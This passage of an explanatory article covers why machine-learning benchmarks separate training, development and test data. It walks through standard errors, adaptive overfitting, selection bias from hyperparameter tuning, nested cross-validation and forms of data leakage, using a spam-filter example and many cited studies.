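# Why benchmarks keep development and test data apart, and how shared tasks protect the test

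## Training, development and test data

In machine learning, a developer supplies many worked examples of a task, and an automatic procedure adjusts a program until its answers fit them. The developer wants the program to do well on new cases, so researchers hold some examples back and score the finished system on those. A benchmark is a task with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to run this check on different systems and compare them. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the method "one simple trick", in which researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank the systems on the test set.

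Testing on held-out data works only if nothing about the system depends on the test examples. This condition is surprisingly hard to meet.

### One spam filter, three sets

Suppose a developer has 10,000 email messages, and a person has marked each one as spam or not spam. The developer shuffles the messages and uses 8,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. This division of the data into parts with different uses is called a split.

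The training set is the data from which the filter learns its parameters, the internal numbers that determine, for instance, how much the word "prize" counts towards classifying a message as spam. The developer may do anything with these 8,000 messages, including reading them, counting their words and running the learning procedure repeatedly. However, the filter's score on them is not reliable evidence of how well it will classify new mail. A program that stored every training message with its label, and looked the label up on request, would score 100% but be useless on new messages. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* points out that memorising any dataset in which no two inputs are alike is enough for perfect training accuracy.

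The learning procedure leaves many choices to the developer. Some are hyperparameters, settings chosen from outside the procedure, such as the learning rate (how far each example moves the parameters) or the number of layers in a neural network. Others include whether to use the sender's address, when to stop training, and how suspicious a message must look before it goes to the junk folder. To make these choices, the developer trains several versions of the filter on the 8,000 training messages, compares them on the 1,000 development messages, and keeps the best. Comparing them on the training set would favour whichever version memorises most. The best version's development score is still slightly too high, because part of its lead is luck, so the developer needs a third set.

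The developer uses the test set to measure the finished filter. After making every choice about the filter, the developer runs it on the last 1,000 messages and reports the result. That score may inform decisions about what to do with the filter, such as whether a company should install it, but not decisions about how the filter works. This rule is easy to break, because a developer who revises the filter after a bad test score has let the test set influence the next version. The University of Cambridge course handout *Dataset splitting* says that the number of runs on the test data must be strictly limited, ideally to one. It also adds a fourth phase, use, after training, development and testing. No correct labels are available in this phase, and the other three prepare for it.

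EU law makes the same division. *Article 3* of the AI Act, on the European Commission's site, defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters". Under the Act, validation data is for evaluating the trained system and tuning its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process", and testing data is for an "independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market.

### The names are a mess

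The Act uses "validation" where this account uses "development", and the two words usually mean the same thing. Cambridge also gives "tuning" as a name for that phase and "evaluation" as a name for testing. The manual for TIBCO's *SANN*, a commercial statistics package, swaps the terms, so the "testing" sample checks the network during training and the "validation" sample provides the final check. Programmers often say "eval set" for data they score during training, which makes it a development set. "Devtest" can mean a second development set or, in some translation datasets, the part on which papers report their results.

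Researchers sometimes use a validation set for testing as well. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has an official validation set, but most papers both developed and tested their models on it, so *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses "validation set" and "test set" interchangeably for that benchmark. The safest way to read any paper is to ignore the label and check which decisions the researchers made after seeing the scores.

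### Why a test score is a valid estimate

Let p be the filter's true accuracy, which is the share of messages it would classify correctly in the whole stream that the 10,000 came from. Nobody can observe p, because nobody can label the whole stream. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats language model tests the same way. The questions in a test are a random draw from a much larger unseen population of questions, and the score on them estimates the score on the population.

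The test score is a sound estimate because the developer fixes the filter before testing it. Let p be the probability that the fixed filter correctly classifies a message drawn at random from the stream. Each test message is drawn independently, so a thousand of them are like a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, and the test score is the fraction of heads. Averaged over all the test sets that could have been drawn, that fraction equals p, which is why statisticians call the estimate unbiased.

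The test messages don't have to be newer than the filter. They may have been on the developer's disk for a year before the filter existed, as long as no information from them influenced it. In a lecture from ISTA, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, the requirement is that the classifier "was chosen independently of" the test examples; otherwise, "things might go wrong".

Unbiased doesn't mean exact. The usual measure of how far a score strays from p by chance is the standard error, which for n independent right-or-wrong items is

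√(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the developer uses the observed score in its place. If the filter classifies 800 of its 1,000 test messages correctly, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 0.0126, which is 1.3 percentage points. For a large sample, the chance errors closely follow the bell-shaped normal curve, so a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The developer can therefore report an accuracy of 80%, plus or minus about 2.5 percentage points.

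The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many messages. It is largest when p is one half. For that worst case, *Generalization in Classification* calculates that 2,500 items give a standard error of one point, and that 10,000 items, about the size of many popular test sets, bring two standard errors down to one point. The chapter notes that thousands of papers a year present improvements of a point or less as important.

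The normal curve is an approximation that can fail badly on small tests. If a filter gets 50 messages out of 50 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 50 messages are too few to show that the filter never makes mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper, warns against the approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve.

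Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation altogether. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives for right-or-wrong outcomes, it says that the probability of a score landing ε or more away from p is at most

2·exp(−2nε²)

This holds for every sample size and every value of p. For the 1,000 test messages, the chance that the score is off by five points or more is at most 2·exp(−5), about 1.3%. At 95% confidence, the bound gives a margin of error of about 4.3 points, compared with 2.5 from the normal curve. The margin is wider because the bound assumes nothing about p. Guaranteeing an error below one point in either direction at the same confidence level takes roughly 18,400 items.

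Both formulas are also valid only if the test items are independent, and in real data they often are not. Spam, for example, comes in campaigns. If the 1,000 test messages were 250 campaigns of four near-copies each, and the filter always treated the copies alike, the test would contain only 250 independent trials and the standard error would double to 2.5 points. Miller measured the effect on real language-model tests by computing the standard error with and without an allowance for related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the error with the allowance was three times the error without it. On a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. On another reading comprehension test, the difference was only about 10%, so no single correction suits every benchmark.

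Comparing two systems takes more data than measuring one, since both scores carry error. If a rival filter scores 82% on the same 1,000 messages, treating the two scores as unrelated gives an interval of about 3.4 points either way around the two-point gap. Miller recommends comparing the systems message by message, because two filters tend to make errors on the same messages and that shared difficulty cancels out. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about 2.4 points either way, so the rival's lead could still be due to chance. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, a two-point gap is often within the noise even on tests of a few thousand items. In its re-analysis of one public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

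All of this is ordinary sampling error, which has the same effect whether or not the test has been compromised. A developer who knows the size of the test set can calculate and report it.

### What goes wrong when test data influence the system

Suppose the filter scores 80% on the test set of 1,000 messages. The developer reads the 200 messages it got wrong, notices that many mention cryptocurrency, and adds a rule for that word. The new version scores 84% on the same test set.

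The messages are still a random sample of the stream, but the claim that the filter classifies each of them correctly with probability p no longer holds. That claim required a filter built independently of these particular messages, and the developer has just adjusted this one to suit them. Some of the four-point gain may be real, because cryptocurrency spam also exists outside the test set, but some may come from quirks of those 200 messages, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

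In the extreme case, the lookup program from earlier is given the 1,000 test messages with their labels, and it tosses a coin for any message it doesn't recognise. It scores 100% on the test, but its true accuracy is 50%. The standard error formula would give zero, and Hoeffding's bound would put the probability of so large a discrepancy at practically zero. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but both formulas assume a filter fixed in advance, and this one was built from the test data.

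A developer who never reads the test messages, but sees the scores and keeps whichever version scores highest, has also used the test data to choose the filter. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, call the result adaptive overfitting, or overfitting caused by reusing a test set. They measure it by the adaptivity gap, the difference between a system's error on the whole population and its error on the test set. The theory doesn't determine how large the gap will be in practice, and it may well be small. Van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, ran experiments on a handful of image and language tasks and found that tuning on the test set inflated scores, but often by little compared with other sources of noise.

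### Two other ways to be disappointed

Roelofs and colleagues point out that people use "overfitting" for almost any unwelcome drop in performance. Two of the other things people call overfitting leave the test score valid.

The first is overfitting to the training set. A filter that scores 99% on its training messages and 80% on the test messages has probably memorised many details that don't help it classify new messages. But 80% is still a fair estimate of how it will do on new mail from the same stream. Memorisation spoils that estimate only if the training set included test messages or close copies of them.

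The other is distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the system meets in use. If all 10,000 messages came from office workers in 2024 and the filter is used on students' mail in 2026, it may score only 70%. Here too the test score was accurate, but for office mail in 2024. A larger test set from the same source would measure performance on that mail more precisely, but it would not better predict performance on the students' mail.

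Adaptive overfitting differs from both because the score is wrong even for the population the test set came from. The most direct way to detect it is to draw new messages from that population and score the unchanged filter on them. In practice, the original source has often changed or disappeared, so researchers have to build a similar test set. Recht and colleagues express the change in a system's error between the old test set and the new one as the sum of three parts: the adaptivity gap, a distribution gap that arises because the new data are never quite like the old, and the chance error of the new sample. The chance error can be calculated, but for a single system it is unclear how to tell the other two apart.

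### From one developer to many

A developer working alone can protect a test set by not looking at it. Benchmarks are public, however, and researchers have a strong incentive to score well on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) observes that the case for a new algorithm now rests largely on beating the best earlier score. Many benchmarks have a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by their scores. In a shared task, many teams build systems for one task and the organisers score them all on the same unseen test set. Because the teams are competing, the organisers have to keep the test data from them.

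## Choosing a system on the development set

Suppose the developer of the spam filter has 100 configurations, each a complete set of choices about the filter. The developer trains them all, keeps the one with the highest development score, and runs only that one on the test set.

A configuration covers everything the developer chooses by comparing development scores. It includes the hyperparameters, the input features, the stopping time and the threshold for junk mail. It can also include the random seed, which is a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. If the filter is a language model with written instructions, the configuration also includes the wording of the prompt. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) treats the steps that prepare the data before training as hyperparameters too.

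### How far the winner's score is too high

Suppose all 100 configurations have the same true accuracy, 80%. Their development scores will still differ, because each has a standard error σ of 1.26 points on 1,000 messages. The developer keeps the configuration with the highest score, and that score is almost certainly above 80% by chance.

The size of the push follows from the normal curve. Write each score as 0.80 + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and assume for now that the 100 values of Z are independent. If Φ(z) is the probability that one of them is below z, the probability that all k of them are below z is Φ(z)^k. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the largest value, k·φ(z)·Φ(z)^(k−1), where φ is the normal curve itself. The average of the largest value is therefore

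c(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz

and the winner's score is too high by σ·c(k) on average. The integral has no simple formula for general k, but a computer evaluates it easily. For 100 configurations c is 2.51, so the excess is 1.26 × 2.51, or about 3.2 points. The developer sees a winner with 83% on the development set, runs it on the test set, and gets about 80%. Nothing happened to the filter in between.

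| Configurations (k) | c(k) | Excess on 1,000 items | Excess on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |

The excess grows slowly with the number of configurations. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a point, even on the smaller set. A common shortcut replaces c(k) with √(2 ln k), but Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that this holds only for large k. For four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, and even for 100 it is about a fifth too high.

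A rougher argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming a normal distribution. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, suppose that all settings are equally good and that each estimate is as likely to fall above the true value as below it. If the estimates are independent, the chance that the best of k estimates is better than the true value is 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 99.9% for ten settings.

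In practice, configurations differ in quality, so the winner's lead over the average is partly real and partly luck. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 configurations are spread around 80% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.26²), or 1.61 points, and the winner scores about 84.0% on average. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share of the winner's lead is the variance of the true accuracies divided by the variance of the scores, here 1/2.6, or 38%. The winner's true accuracy is therefore about 81.6%, so tuning has gained 1.6 points rather than the apparent 4.0.

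With 10,000 development messages, the same calculation gives a winning filter that scores 82.7%, with a true score of 82.3%. The larger set makes the score more accurate and leads to the choice of a better filter.

### Similar configurations

The calculation assumed independent errors, as though the developer had drawn a new set of 1,000 messages for each configuration. In practice the developer scores every configuration on the same messages, so the difficulty the configurations share cancels out, as it did in the comparison of two filters.

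If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, each error splits into a part common to all the configurations and a part of its own, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). The common part averages out to zero, so the excess becomes

σ · √(1 − ρ) · c(k)

For the 100 filters and 1,000 messages, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the excess from 3.2 points to 2.2, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.0. With 100 copies of one filter, every score is the same, so there is no excess.

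Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the excess in their own software, Orcetra, which tries dozens of models on a table of data within a minute and keeps the best. The original version made that choice on the test data, in effect using the test set as a development set. The winning score was at most 0.27 points too high, about a fifth of what σ√(2 ln k) predicts. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference to the shared test rows, but some of it must come from the formula, an approximation that overestimates the excess for a few dozen candidates. By their accounting, even this small excess added 4.8 percentage points to Orcetra's win rate against two established competitors, because many of the contests were close.

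Choosing a system on a very small development set can inflate its score considerably. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and kept a new version whenever it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A score on 16 questions has a standard error of 10 points or more, so a gap of this size is unsurprising, but people do tune prompts on a handful of examples. Hu and Tang propose scoring the first and current instructions on 64 questions not used for selection. This removes the bias on average, though a single estimate of the gain is still off by about 6 points.

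### When tuning picks a worse system

An inflated development score does no harm if the developer ignores it and reports the test score. But noise in the development scores can also lead the developer to choose the wrong configuration, and measuring that configuration again does not correct the choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that this effect is usually mild, but that in about 10% of cases the chosen configuration did worse on new data than the default settings or the first configuration tried.

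Having more hyperparameters gives more room to overfit the measure used for tuning. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) compared two versions of one classifier on 13 benchmarks. The simple version had one scale setting for all the input features, and the flexible version had a separate one for each. The flexible version can copy the simple one by setting all its scales equal, so with perfect tuning it would do at least as well. In practice, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the benchmarks, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On the heart-disease data, the flexible version looked better by the measure used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple version.

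In another experiment, Cawley and Talbot tracked error during tuning on artificial data with a known answer. The estimated error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments fitted accidents of the sample. Tuning can therefore overfit the development set, just as training can overfit the training set. Stopping the search early helps, as does using a larger development set. When they enlarged theirs from 64 to 256 items, the chosen settings clustered much more tightly around the best ones.

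### Nested cross-validation

The developer can set aside 2,000 of the 10,000 messages for development and testing, but a medical researcher with tissue samples from only 40 patients has too few to spare. The usual solution is cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into, say, ten parts called folds, trains on nine, scores on the tenth, and repeats until every fold has been scored once. The researcher then averages the ten scores. Every sample contributes to the average, and no model is scored on a sample it was trained on.

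Trouble starts when the researcher runs cross-validation for many settings, picks the setting with the lowest error, and reports that error. It is a winner's score, with the same bias as before. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Stone was the first to distinguish clearly between cross-validation for choosing a model and cross-validation for assessing one. Nested cross-validation does both, with one loop inside the other:

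1. Divide the data into outer folds and put one of them aside.
2. On the remaining data, run the entire tuning procedure. That means an ordinary cross-validation for every configuration, the choice of the best one, and a final training run with it on all the remaining data.
3. Score the resulting model on the fold put aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer folds and average the scores.

The held-out fold has no influence on the choice of configuration, so its score is free of the winner's bias. Different rounds may choose different configurations. This is not a problem, because the average score estimates how well the whole procedure works, including tuning. To get a model to use, the researcher runs the tuning procedure once more on all the data. The nested estimate takes a lot of computing time. With 100 configurations and ten folds in each loop, it requires 10,000 training runs,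 plus ten to retrain the winners.

Varma and Simon measured the bias on artificial datasets of 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 simulated gene measurements per sample and no difference between the classes. Any classifier is then wrong half the time on new samples. After tuning, however, the lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. For the first type, almost a fifth of the datasets gave an error below 30%, which a researcher could easily mistake for a real effect. The biases, 12 and 8 points, are large because each dataset has so few samples. Even the proportion of heads in 40 coin tosses has a standard error of about 8 points.

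Nested cross-validation estimated an average error of 54.2% for the first classifier, which was a little too pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That can't be quite right, because the two classes did not differ, so more data would not have helped. A more likely cause is that they left out one sample at a time from classes of equal size, so the left-out sample always belonged to the class with fewer training samples. When they added a real difference between the classes and used the other classifier, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%. The smaller training set could plausibly explain that gap.

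The bias is much smaller on larger datasets. Cawley and Talbot compared tuning once on all the data, before cross-validation, with tuning afresh inside each fold. Across their 13 benchmarks, tuning once made the error look 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower, even with only two hyperparameters, and the difference was statistically significant on all but two benchmarks. A bias of this size matters because competing algorithms on these benchmarks often differ by no more than that.

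Cawley and Talbot also showed that such a bias can make one classifier falsely appear the best. They took three classifiers that performed about equally well when each was tuned separately for every division of the data. They then re-evaluated one of them using a popular shortcut, which tunes on only the first five divisions and uses the median settings for the rest. That classifier now appeared significantly better than the other two. Using the shortcut for all three doesn't fully solve the problem, because it inflated the results of some classifiers more than others, especially those with unreliable tuning.

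Not every comparison needs two loops. The bias can be negligible if a researcher compares only a few stable models, according to *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict the properties of chemicals.

### A fourth split for neural networks

A neural network normally passes through its training data many times, and each pass is called an epoch. With too many epochs, the network starts to memorise the training data, so developers score it on the development set after every epoch and keep the version that did best. Van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, points out that this makes the development set part of the training procedure. Developers use it to choose the epoch in every run, then use it again to compare the runs.

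*GeNeX* (2026) counts N training runs with q saved versions each as N × q evaluations on the validation set, so 100 runs of 30 epochs give 3,000 chances for a version to score well by luck. These amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent chances, because versions a few epochs apart make mostly the same errors, but the development scores are still too high.

Van der Goot thinks researchers noticed this and moved their comparisons to the test set, which brings the problems of repeated use by many people. To check, van der Goot took 100 random papers from the 2010 and 2020 proceedings of ACL, the main conference on language processing, and counted the new models evaluated on test data in each. Half of the 2010 papers had fewer than four, compared with only a quarter of the 2020 papers. One annotator did the counting and often had to work out which split a result came from because the paper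 didn't state it. The count also leaves out baselines and repeated runs with different seeds, so the true number of test runs was higher in both years.

Van der Goot proposes a fourth part of the data, the tune split, for choosing the epoch. The developer trains on the training set, picks the best epoch of each run on the tune set, compares the finished runs on the development set, and confirms the main result on the test set. This leaves less data for training, so van der Goot suggests settling the hyperparameters first, then adding the tune set to the training set for one final run and picking its epoch on the development set.

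Van der Goot tried this with two parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences, on datasets in nine languages. The tune split often led to different hyperparameters, but none of the differences in test performance was statistically significant. Van der Goot nevertheless concludes that one parser clearly improved, which the results don't support. The better argument for the tune split is that it leaves researchers a development set for comparing versions and studying errors without using the test data.

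### Reporting how much tuning went in

If a team tries 1,000 configurations of its own method and five of a rival's, its method has an advantage even when the test set is clean. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) therefore recommend reporting the development score as a function of the tuning budget, measured in configurations tried or computing time. They estimate the expected best score from n random configurations, for every n up to the number tried.

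This takes no extra experiments. Let P(v) be the share of the observed scores that are at most v, and P⁻(v) the share that are below v. If n scores are drawn at random from the observed ones, with repeats allowed, the highest is exactly v with probability P(v)ⁿ − P⁻(v)ⁿ. The expected best score is then

Σ v · (P(v)ⁿ − P⁻(v)ⁿ)

where the sum runs over the different scores observed. Suppose a researcher tried four configurations, with scores of 70, 75, 78 and 82. A budget of one gives the plain average, 76.3. A budget of two gives 78.7, and a budget of four gives 80.5.

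The resulting curves can cross. On a task of sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, logistic regression, a simple, old method, had a higher expected score than a neural network for budgets below about ten configurations. Above that, the neural network was better. Researchers who tried five configurations of each would have picked a different winner from researchers who tried 50, and both would have been right for their budgets. Dodge and Gururangan's team also estimated how much tuning it took to reach a published score. For one well-known reading-comprehension model, whose original paper hadn't reported its tuning budget, they needed 55 configurations and 18 days of GPU time before the expected score matched the published one.

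Of 50 papers picked at random from EMNLP 2018, a large language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, 24% reported a development score, and only 10% reported the number of configurations tried.

The formula tends to give slightly low estimates. In the example above, the best of the four configurations scored 82, but the estimate for a budget of four is 80.5, because drawing with repeats sometimes misses the best one. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that the estimator is biased, found that its errors tend to be on the low side, and derived an unbiased one. Some of the original team replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong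 conclusions about which model was better. An estimator that is always a little low can rank two models more reliably than one that is right on average but varies more.

A more important limitation in practice is that the curve consists of development scores, so it includes the winner's excess. For the 100 filters, it would climb from 80% towards 83% as the budget grew, even though all of them are equally good. The curve is a good record of effort, but researchers still have to measure the result on the test set.

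### How large each part should be

The spam filter's split of 80%, 10% and 10% is common, but the number of items matters more than the percentage. Of a million messages, 10% is 100,000, enough to estimate an accuracy of 80% with a standard error of 0.13 points. Few developers need that much precision, and most of those messages would be more useful in the training set. Of 500 messages, 10% is only 50, and the standard error at the same accuracy is about 5.7 points, which is too large for the score to be much use.

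The development set has to be large enough to separate the configurations the developer is choosing between. If two filters are truly half a point apart, both near 80%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the better one will score higher on a development set of 1,000 messages only about 65% of the time. With 10,000 messages, this rises to 89%. The test set needs enough items to support the developer's final claim. If the claim is that the filter beats a rival by one point, a test set that can only detect a three-point difference is too small.

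In slides on the tune split, van der Goot suggests a rule for language data that comes with a separate test set. If there are fewer than 3,000 sentences, half should go to training and a quarter each to tuning and development. If there are more, tuning and development should get 750 sentences each, and training should get the rest. A fixed size is sensible because the tuning and development sets don't need to grow with the data, but whether 750 sentences are enough depends on how small the differences are between the systems being compared.

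### Fixed splits or random ones

Many datasets come with an official division, or standard split, that everyone uses. This makes results from different papers comparable, but it also means that every comparison depends on one draw of test items. On one of Cawley and Talbot's benchmarks, two classifiers were so close that one won on 64 of 100 random divisions and the other on 36. If one of those 36 had been the standard split, the field would have ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order.

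Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested how much this matters for part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For nearly two decades, researchers had compared taggers on one split of *Wall Street Journal* text, with 38,219 training, 5,527 development and 5,462 test sentences. Gorman and Bedrick ran six taggers published between 2000 and 2018, each reported to be the best of its day. On the standard split they reproduced the published ranking, and every difference was statistically significant.

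Gorman and Bedrick then shuffled the sentences into 20 new splits of the same proportions and ran everything again. Most of the ranking held, and four of the five neighbouring pairs differed significantly on at least 19 of the 20 splits. The exception was the Stanford tagger, which had beaten an older tagger, LAPOS, by 0.13 points on the standard split. Its lead was significant on only one random split, and on two it did worse than LAPOS. When the labels in the text were corrected, it did worse on 14 of the 20. They conclude that anyone claiming a new best result should confirm it on several random splits and correct statistically for the number of tests.

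In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) argue that randomly splitting an old corpus can't show how a tagger will do on tomorrow's newspaper, which is what a user wants to know. They trained systems for seven language tasks and compared their scores on random splits with their scores on new samples from similar sources, such as another news agency or the following year's headlines. The scores on random splits were too optimistic for all seven tasks. In one task, where the system had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, it made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on the random splits, but 45% fewer on new text. The ranking of systems could also change. Removing one component from their tagger lowered its score on random splits but slightly raised it on the new sample.

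"We Need to Talk About Random Splits" recommends several independent test sets. Where those are too expensive, it suggests splits that deliberately make the test data differ from the training data, such as training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Scores on these splits were closer than scores on random splits to the results on new samples, but they were still too high on more than half of the tasks.

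The two papers ask different questions, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Gorman and Bedrick ask whether a ranking depends on which sentences are in the test set, and repeated random splits are a good way to check. Søgaard and colleagues ask how well a system does on text from elsewhere, so the gap they measure includes distribution shift, which reshuffling one corpus cannot reveal. A researcher needs evidence on both questions to claim that one tagger is better than another in general.

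Random splits also have practical drawbacks. Van der Goot notes that results from different papers become harder to compare if each paper draws its own split. When the dataset is reshuffled, no test set stays hidden, because sentences in one paper's test set are in another's training set.

Shuffling sentences also breaks up documents, so part of an article can end up in the training set and the rest in the test set. In the standard split of the *Journal* text, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in a single training article and once in the test set. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that the taggers scored slightly higher on random splits because those splits distribute such words more evenly. Part of the increase probably also comes from training on other sentences from the same articles.

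## How test answers leak into a system

Leakage occurs when information about the test data influences the system being tested. Splitting an article between the training and test sets is a mild case, because the tagger gains little more than a few rare words. Other leaks can make a useless system look excellent. Leaks can happen when a researcher prepares and splits the data, when a developer gathers text to train a language model, or during the test itself.

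### Copies, people and dates

The simplest leak is a duplicate. If the same message is in both the training set and the test set, the spam filter can classify it from memory. Let d be the share of test messages that have a copy in the training set, and suppose the filter gets all of them right. If its accuracy on the other messages is p, its score is

d + (1 − d)p

A filter with a true accuracy of 80% scores 82% when a tenth of the test messages have copies.

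Researchers sometimes create the duplicates themselves. When one class is rare, they often oversample it, which means copying its examples until the classes are about the same size. Suppose a developer has ten copies of each spam message, then shuffles everything and puts 80% in the training set. The chance that a test copy has none of its nine other copies in the training set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. The developer should split the data first and then copy messages only within the training set.

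Two records of one person can have the same effect as a duplicate. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a study of tissue images that used the same patients for training and testing, although it claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. This mistake is easy to make with medical collections. ChestX-ray14, a public set of chest X-rays, has 112,120 images of only 30,805 people, so a random split by image puts many patients in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well partly by recognising a patient's anatomy. Splitting by patient prevents this. Biologists who predict what proteins do have a similar problem with families of related proteins, which they can address by keeping each family in one set.

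Whether related records count as a leak depends on what claim the test is meant to support. Much new spam comes from campaigns already in a spam filter's training data, so a test set that excluded those campaigns would be harder than real mail. But a random shuffle probably makes the test too easy, because it spreads every campaign across the training and test sets.

For the same reason, Kapoor and Narayanan say that when a system predicts the future, its test set should contain nothing older than the training data. Shuffling the spam data breaks this rule, because the filter may train on December's messages and be tested on June's. To support a claim about next month's mail, the developer should train the filter on the oldest messages and test it on the newest.

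A feature can also reveal the label. One study in Kapoor and Narayanan's survey predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The equivalent for email would be a column that records whether the user moved the message to the junk folder, which is always blank when a message arrives. No split can fix the inflated score, even with a fresh test set from the same table, because the test set would contain the column too. Somebody who knows the data has to check that each feature's value would exist at the moment of prediction.

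### Choosing predictors before the split

Before training, researchers usually fill in missing values, rescale numbers and discard features that look useless. If they do this to the whole dataset, the test items influence the system. The textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) gives the best-known example, and slides from the University of Michigan open with the numbers from that example.

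A researcher has 50 samples, half from each of two classes, and 5,000 predictors, which might be measurements of gene activity. The predictors are random numbers with no connection to the classes, so the true error is 50%, as in Varma and Simon's simulations. The researcher does the following:

1. Using all 50 samples, find the 100 predictors that correlate most strongly with the class labels.
2. Build a classifier on those 100 predictors. The textbook uses the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new sample the class of the training sample most like it.
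3. Estimate the classifier's error by cross-validation, keeping the same 100 predictors throughout.

Over 50 simulated datasets, the estimated error averaged 3%.

With 50 samples, the correlation between a random predictor and the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 such predictors, the 100 most strongly correlated with the labels will all have correlations of about 0.33 or more, positive or negative, by chance. Although each predicts the labels only weakly, the 100 together separate the classes almost perfectly. Cross-validation can't reveal that these correlations are due to chance, because the researcher chose the predictors using the labels of all 50 samples, including those in the held-out fold.

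The correct procedure is to choose the predictors again in each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds. The chosen predictors then have no connection to the labels in the held-out fold, so the estimated error is near 50%.

Stanford University's course notes *K-fold cross-validation* describe a version with 200 people and 1,000 genes, in which the researcher fits a logistic regression to the best 20 genes. The notes give an error of 3%, which is hard to believe. With 200 people, the weakest of those 20 genes would have a chance correlation of only about 0.16, and a rough calculation puts the estimated error a little above 20%. That is still far below the true 50%, but the bias depends heavily on the number of predictors per sample.

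*Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* recounts how Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined analyses of real data that had made the mistake of selecting predictors before cross-validation. The analyses had fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 predictors. Cross-validation after selection put the error close to zero, while samples set aside from the start gave error rates 15 to 20 points higher. In one case, the estimated error could still be zero after they scrambled the class labels. Scrambling is a good check on any analysis, because a sound procedure should do no better than guessing on scrambled labels.

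*On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (Moscovich and Rosset, 2019) shows that preprocessing can bias cross-validation even when it ignores the labels. The textbook's one exception therefore does not hold in general. It allows selection that ignores the labels, such as keeping the 1,000 predictors that vary most, before cross-validation because this "does not give the predictors an unfair advantage". The simplest example of the bias comes from centring, the routine step of subtracting the average from every value. A test item that was included in the average has pulled it towards itself. If N values have variance σ², a value that was part of the average has variance σ²(1 − 1/N) after centring, but a new value has σ²(1 + 1/N). The test items therefore vary slightly less than the data the system will meet later.

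For the 10,000 messages this is negligible. With ten samples the two variances are 0.9σ² and 1.1σ², which could matter. Moscovich and Rosset found that preprocessing without labels can bias the estimated error substantially in either direction, depending on the data, the method and the sizes of the sets. They also read 20 papers from *Science* that used cross-validation, and in seven the researchers had done some preprocessing of this kind on the whole dataset. They don't show that any of the seven reached a wrong conclusion, and they say that the practical effect needs more research. The problem is easy to avoid. The researcher calculates the average from the training set alone and subtracts it from every item, and common software packages do this automatically.

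### Leakage across the sciences

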